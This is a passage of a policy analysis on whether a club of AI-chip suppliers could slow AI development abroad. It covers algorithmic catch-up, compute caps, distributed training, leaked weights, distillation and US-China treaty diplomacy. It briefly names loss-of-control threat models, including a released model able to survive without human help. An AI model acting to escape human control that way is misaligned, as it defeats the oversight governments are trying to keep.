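A low estimate of the rate of progress gives some idea of how much scarcity could help the club. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, with R at 8 and g at 1.2, the delay would be just over three years. That is probably close to the longest delay the club could hope for, because outsiders would keep improving their data.

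### When the leaders stop

Followers have so far been able to learn from the leaders' methods and models. If the leaders stopped at the cap, followers could still use that work to match the leaders' last models, but they would have to figure out how to surpass them on their own.

Where members set the cap therefore matters a good deal. If they stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, an outsider would catch up quickly but slow down before reaching the dangerous level. If they instead introduce the cap only after training a model and finding it dangerous, the outsider would have an example to copy, and the fast catch-up rates in Scher's data would apply all the way to that level.

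The leaders could also keep helping outsiders without meaning to. A company forbidden to train larger models would have a strong reason to work on efficiency instead. If it published the results, a developer outside the club could use them on its own chips. Members would at least need to keep such methods secret, which is hard when thousands of researchers know them and can change jobs.

### If AI does the research

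AI systems may already be speeding up their own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

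OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. The company published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years.

Both results have less dramatic explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company began large-scale training in reasoning, and suggests that Anthropic got the same boost later.

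If automation did double the pace of algorithmic progress, a would be squared. An a of 3 would become 9, and the delay under full denial would fall from 19 months to about 10. An a of 10 would become 100, and the delay would fall from 10 months to 5.

Outsiders might not get the full benefit of automated research, because the AI systems that do it run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration rules out a compute shortage stopping these gains almost immediately, but a shortage could still do so later. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson argues that the need for ever larger runs probably slows automated research only slightly. Both arguments are about companies that already have huge numbers of chips, and a developer cut off by the club would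 feel any shortage sooner.

### What should the cap measure?

A cap on training compute is easy to define, but it permits more capable models every year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a common measure that is closer to capability. Companies could agree not to pass a certain level of loss until they can properly monitor the resulting models. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms.

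A limit on pretraining loss would also miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have let through nearly all the progress in between.

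Neither measure covers the extra ability a model gains when it runs longer on each problem. Barnett notes that governments may have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, though the most demanding uses might need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

A supplier club could use pretraining loss for its own developers, who can let auditors test their models. This would be of little use against outsiders, because a government that rejected the cap is unlikely to let the club test its models. The club can only estimate how many chips such a government has.

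### Chips already installed

In the model, the largest outside run grows gradually, but a government could enlarge it suddenly by taking chips from other work. A month-long run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 100,000 H100s, or around 6% of the computing power China had in spring 2026, excluding rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so owners of the rest could redirect a large amount to training.

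A shortage of chips would stop only much larger runs. A run of 10²⁸ calculations would occupy all of China's own chips for more than five months, even if chips of different makes and in different cities worked together perfectly.

Installed chips also become more useful as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024, or 100 if it rose tenfold each year.

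Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips leave few records, governments may hide some in military data centres, and any state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile. Scher and colleagues propose mandatory monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A supplier club could impose that rule on its members and on buyers that wanted more chips, but not on a state that had given up on getting more.

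### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the processors have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while and then combine the results, which requires far less communication. Barnett cites a 2026 project by Lidin and colleagues that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, using computers whose owners did not have to trust each other.

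Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the compute it needs. A government that openly rejects the cap has little reason to do this, unless it lacks a large enough site or fears an attack on one. The technique is more useful to someone who wants to hide a run in a country that has accepted the rules.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, but a few small clusters could together reach that limit in a year. A cluster of sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed performs about 2 × 10²³ calculations in a year, so five clusters would be enough, and their chips would cost about $2.5 million in total. Reaching 10²⁶ in a year would take about 500 clusters, which would be far harder to hide.

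As defences, Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, shrink their permitted size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or have intelligence agencies search for such projects. A supplier club could help by selling to a few large cloud companies rather than thousands of small buyers, which would leave fewer private clusters to search.

### Copied and released weights

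None of these delays applies if an outsider gets a finished model. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte of weights, roughly the size of a leading open model, in a little over two hours. Running the model takes only a few processors, and the club could not realistically keep that few out of a country.

It is hard to verify that a dangerous model has been deleted, because training produces many copies on different machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A company may delete every copy it knows of and still be unable to prove to a rival government that none remain. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models.

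A copied model would also help its new owner build a better one. The owner could continue training it and skip the most expensive stage, or use it to do AI research. Either would shorten the time to the next dangerous level.

If a supplier club's limit failed suddenly, the most likely source would be the members' own laboratories, whose model weights could be released or stolen. Members could forbid the release of weights above a certain capability and require companies to protect them against theft, but they could not force outsiders to do the same. If a Chinese company matched a restricted American model and published the weights, anyone could download them, including people in countries that had accepted every rule.

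### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation gives an outsider less than the weights would, but it requires no theft. Ho describes an early demonstration in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Frontier models are much harder to reproduce, because a developer needs examples of everything it wants the new model to do.

If the club's members stopped at a level that was still safe, outsiders could use distillation to approach that level but would need their own research to pass it. The danger would be greater if members limited only the release of weights and kept selling access to ever stronger models.

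Members could restrict who uses their best models and watch for customers who collect the models' answers in bulk. These measures would work best for models that are not publicly available. A model with a billion users produces too much text to keep out of other companies' training data.

### Which limits the club could hold

The club has the most control over the scale of training and the least over models that already exist. The estimates below assume that all the main suppliers take part and that enforcement is good.

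| Limit | How long it might hold outside the club | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| No runs beyond what outsiders' existing chips can support | Into the early 2030s | Chinese lithography machines |
| No models better than today's best American ones | 8 to 14 months, or up to three years if research slows too | Better algorithms |
| No runs above 10²⁶ calculations | Hardly at all in China, longer in countries with few chips | Chips already installed |
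| Safety tests for developers in countries that buy the club's chips | As long as those countries need the chips | Substitutes, or loss of trust in the club |
| No use of a dangerous model whose weights have leaked | Not at all | Copies |

A limit on the scale of training runs would last longest, because China is unlikely to make 7 nm chips in volume with its own immersion lithography machines before about 2032. But it would do the least to keep outsiders from developing a particular dangerous ability, since better algorithms would let them reach it with smaller runs. A cap on capability would stop working years before allied control of chipmaking equipment did.

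A club could therefore support a slowdown of about a year, the lower end of what Amodei asks for, but could not by itself support the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. With g at 1.2 and a at 3, a ten-year delay would require the largest outside run to be less than 1/300,000 of the cap.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. A supplier club has little direct control over any of these outside its own territory. It can do more about the spread of chips and chip factories, which Barnett rates as difficult rather than almost impossible to reverse.

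Barnett also warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Members that waited for clear proof of danger might by then have trained the model they wanted to prevent.

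## Would a supplier club help or hinder a wider agreement?

A supplier club could probably keep outsiders from surpassing today's best models for about a year. A longer limit would need China's consent, and a club might make that consent easier or harder to get.

### The case that a club prepares the way

A few governments can start work sooner than a hundred, and a later treaty could take over what they build. By the time China came to negotiate, the suppliers could already have a registry of chips, trained inspectors and several years' experience with developers' attempts to evade the rules. They could also offer access to chips as an incentive to join.

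In the nuclear case, a supplier club supported a wider treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections as a condition for exporting nuclear equipment, but it did not list the equipment. A committee of suppliers published the list in 1974, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met the following year, extended it. The treaty provided a legal basis for inspections, and the suppliers made it harder for countries that refused them to buy equipment. France helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group 17 years before it joined the treaty, so the group restrained French exports before the treaty did.

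The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, grew from 24 countries to every member of the United Nations. Its parties stopped trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India joined only after the richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, which suggests that trade restrictions alone would not have been enough.

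Both precedents differ from a chip club. In each case, governments had negotiated an open treaty before most of the restrictions on outsiders took effect. The Soviet Union was also a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the two rival superpowers were restricting third countries together. No such treaty preceded the 2023 understanding, and its target was the other leading AI power.

### The case that denial closes the way

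China objected to this kind of club in 2023. On 18 October, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. The Chinese government will probably see a safety inspection run by the club as another attempt to obstruct its AI development, or as spying.

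American officials have given China reason to suspect that the controls are meant to preserve an American lead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is the purpose of the controls, China can't satisfy them by making its models safer.

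Refusing sales may also use up the club's leverage before talks begin. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". China may have its own immersion lithography machines in volume sometime between 2028 and 2031. If the suppliers only refuse sales until then, they will have less to offer when they propose a deal.

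The evidence that denying China chips makes it refuse to talk is weak. Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI with Washington in September 2026, after four years of broad chip controls, and Xi met President Trump on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened those controls again. But these talks required little of China. Nobody has yet asked it to accept a limit on training, so its willingness to do so is untested.

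### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers could further train an existing model with up to 10²³ calculations.

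Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. They would search for the chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use and surprise inspections. Only groups of chips with no more computing power or memory than 16 H100s could stay outside. To stop owners from dividing a large cluster on paper, the draft counts chips as one group if they share a building, exchange more than 25 gigabits a second or work together on a task. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

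The draft also restricts research, which is the most intrusive part of the plan. Inspectors would interview researchers, and anyone training a medium-sized model could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. In an emergency, a technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

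Members would refuse to supply AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries that stayed out, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues expect that without such enforcement, a deal between the United States and China would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

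The table separates what supplier states could contribute to this treaty from what only China could.

| Part of the draft | What the supplier states provide | What Beijing has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Laws for their own developers | A law for Chinese developers |
| Finding existing chips | Records of past sales | Searches in China, including of military sites |
| Tracking new chips | Production records from TSMC, Samsung and others | The same records from SMIC and Huawei |
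| Checking how owners use chips | Security features in future processors | Foreign inspectors, and similar features in Chinese chips |
| Limits on research | Supervision of their own researchers | Interviews with Chinese researchers |
| Denying chips to outsiders | Export controls on chips and equipment | A promise not to supply those outsiders itself |

The suppliers' sales records would help much less in China than elsewhere. By ChinaTalk's count, legal purchases from foreign companies made up only about a quarter of the AI computing power inside China in spring 2026. Chinese companies had made or smuggled in the rest. Chinese chipmakers' records would therefore be essential, and the club could not get them without China's consent.

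China's importance in the last row of the table will grow. A club without China can deny chips to most third countries today because China can't make enough even for itself. Once China has chips to export, it could supply any country the club refuses.

The draft also relies on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese controls, but none of these governments would have a vote on the original council. Scher and colleagues would let the council add states with particular leverage over AI. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that the Netherlands would want a seat before making any commitment. Taiwan is harder to include, because Beijing does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Taiwan could enforce the same rules through its own export law, or join under another name, as it does in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

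Scher and colleagues concede that no government has the will to adopt their treaty. They propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A supplier club could start some of that work, but could make the later stages harder if Beijing saw it as hostile.

### Racing, restraint and sabotage

An agreement also depends on whether each government would prefer it to winning the race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments should prefer an agreement. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

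They then show that both assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. Only a very sudden jump in ability would give such an advantage, and developers are most likely to lose control during a sudden jump. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to end American democracy.

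Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. In the two-supplier game, by contrast, each government did better by selling regardless of what the other did, unless there was a penalty. The scores below are invented to illustrate a trust dilemma.

| One government's choice | Score if the other holds back | Score if the other races |
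|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other government holds back, a government scores 4p on average by holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, by racing. Holding back is better when p is above 50%, and inspections help by raising p.

Chip controls change this calculation for both countries. If having fewer chips makes racing worth half a point less to China, China should hold back as long as it is more than 25% sure that the United States will too. But if the same controls make racing worth half a point more to the United States, Washington should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that China will. Controls can also lower China's trust in American intentions, which would cancel some or all of their benefit. A club that also bound American developers would avoid making a race more attractive to Washington.

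In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject an American bid for monopoly, for a similar reason. Satellites could easily see a giant government project in the desert, and China would respond before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his coauthors don't trust a negotiated halt either, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

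"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on deterrence. Any state that sought dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project, first with cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To make deterrence more stable, governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

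The disagreement is mostly about whether inspectors could recognise a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, since the leading companies train frontier models for commercial use and already use AI to build the next ones. The same problem weakens deterrence, because a government has to decide when ordinary commercial progress has become a bid for dominance, and a mistake could start a war. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, setting such thresholds is a problem with no purely technical solution.

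Hendrycks and colleagues give chip controls a large role, mainly against terrorists and small hostile states. They compare chips to uranium, which the great powers all wanted to keep from others, and want governments to know where every high-end chip is. Scher and colleagues likewise aim their controls at countries outside a proposed treaty that would include China. A club that first directed its controls at third countries could therefore share a goal with China, whereas the 2023 understanding was directed against China.

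### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

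Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be useful groundwork for a wider agreement, because inspectors can't enforce a common limit without common tests. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

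The leaders differed in the same way in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that covered only the use of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments limits training or lets either country inspect the other.

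In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen suggesting that the US and Chinese governments might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. The same reasoning supports beginning with incident reports and shared tests, though the two governments risk never getting beyond them.

China also has its own plans for global governance. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and published an action plan with a central role for the United Nations and a promise to help developing countries build AI capacity. According to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. These proposals appeal to countries that resent export controls,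 and they would give China a large part in writing the rules. They include neither inspections of Chinese data centres nor a cap on training, so they don't show that China would accept either.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker an agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

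Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent experts to check safety (EconoTimes 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*). Burnham read MPs a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute also warned that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

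The G20 is a reasonable place to seek a wider agreement. Its members include China and four of the six main supplier governments (the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The Netherlands is represented only through the EU, and Taiwan isn't represented. But G20 declarations aren't binding, and because the group works by consensus, a single reluctant member could weaken the text. Even a weak agreement could help a supplier club, because the club could make chip sales depend on standards that China had helped to write.

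### What would make joining better than building

Access to chips may be enough to persuade most countries to join. Saudi Arabia has no realistic prospect of making advanced processors, so it would be choosing between the club's chips and whatever China could spare. China can join and keep building its own supply as insurance. It would almost certainly refuse an agreement that required it to give up its chip industry, because it would have no supply of its own if the club later stopped selling to it. The club would do better to let China keep its factories and ask it to register the chips they make and allow inspectors to check them.

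The club would then need to offer China something that stays valuable as Chinese chips improve. The obvious candidate is a binding limit on American developers, because China can't provide that itself. Suppose, as before, that foreign chips are worth 10 to China and inspections are worth −4, and that American restraint is worth another 5.

| What the club offers | Chance of delivery that China needs to expect |
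|---|---|
| Chips worth 10 | Over 40% |
| Chips worth 10 and American restraint | Over 27% |
| Chips worth 6 and American restraint | Over 36% |
| American restraint alone | Over 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the two offers work better together. They also suggest that the club should make its offer while its chips are still worth a lot. A strict training cap would lower the chips' value somewhat, though China would still want efficient processors to run the models the agreement allowed.

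For an offer to resume sales to be credible, Congress would have to write it into law. The bills before it in December 2026 would block sales for fixed periods, whatever China does. Congress could instead let a ban end early once an international agency confirmed that China was complying. The five-year limit in the original House text of the MATCH Act would run until about the end of 2031. China may have its own immersion machines by then, so a promise to resume sales only then would be worth little.

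The allies would have a reason to support such a clause. ASML and Tokyo Electron lose Chinese sales for as long as a policy of denial lasts, but conditional access could let them regain some of those sales if China complied. Selling China more lithography machines would weaken the club's future leverage, though selling it finished processors would carry less of that risk.

China would also want a vote. In 1992 the United States lifted sanctions on sales of satellites and fast computers to China after Beijing promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a suppliers' club that it had not joined. So China has accepted limits before in exchange for access to technology. But Washington imposed sanctions again the next year over missile parts sold to Pakistan, and when China applied for membership in 2004, the members did not admit it. A deal that required China to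 follow rules that others write and judge would remind Beijing of that experience. The veto in Scher and colleagues' draft would answer this complaint, but it would also let China block any finding against itself.

Washington would also have to stop trading chip access for other things, such as the Chinese magnets that Lutnick linked to the return of H20 sales. Beijing has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips while it can get chips by supplying rare earths.
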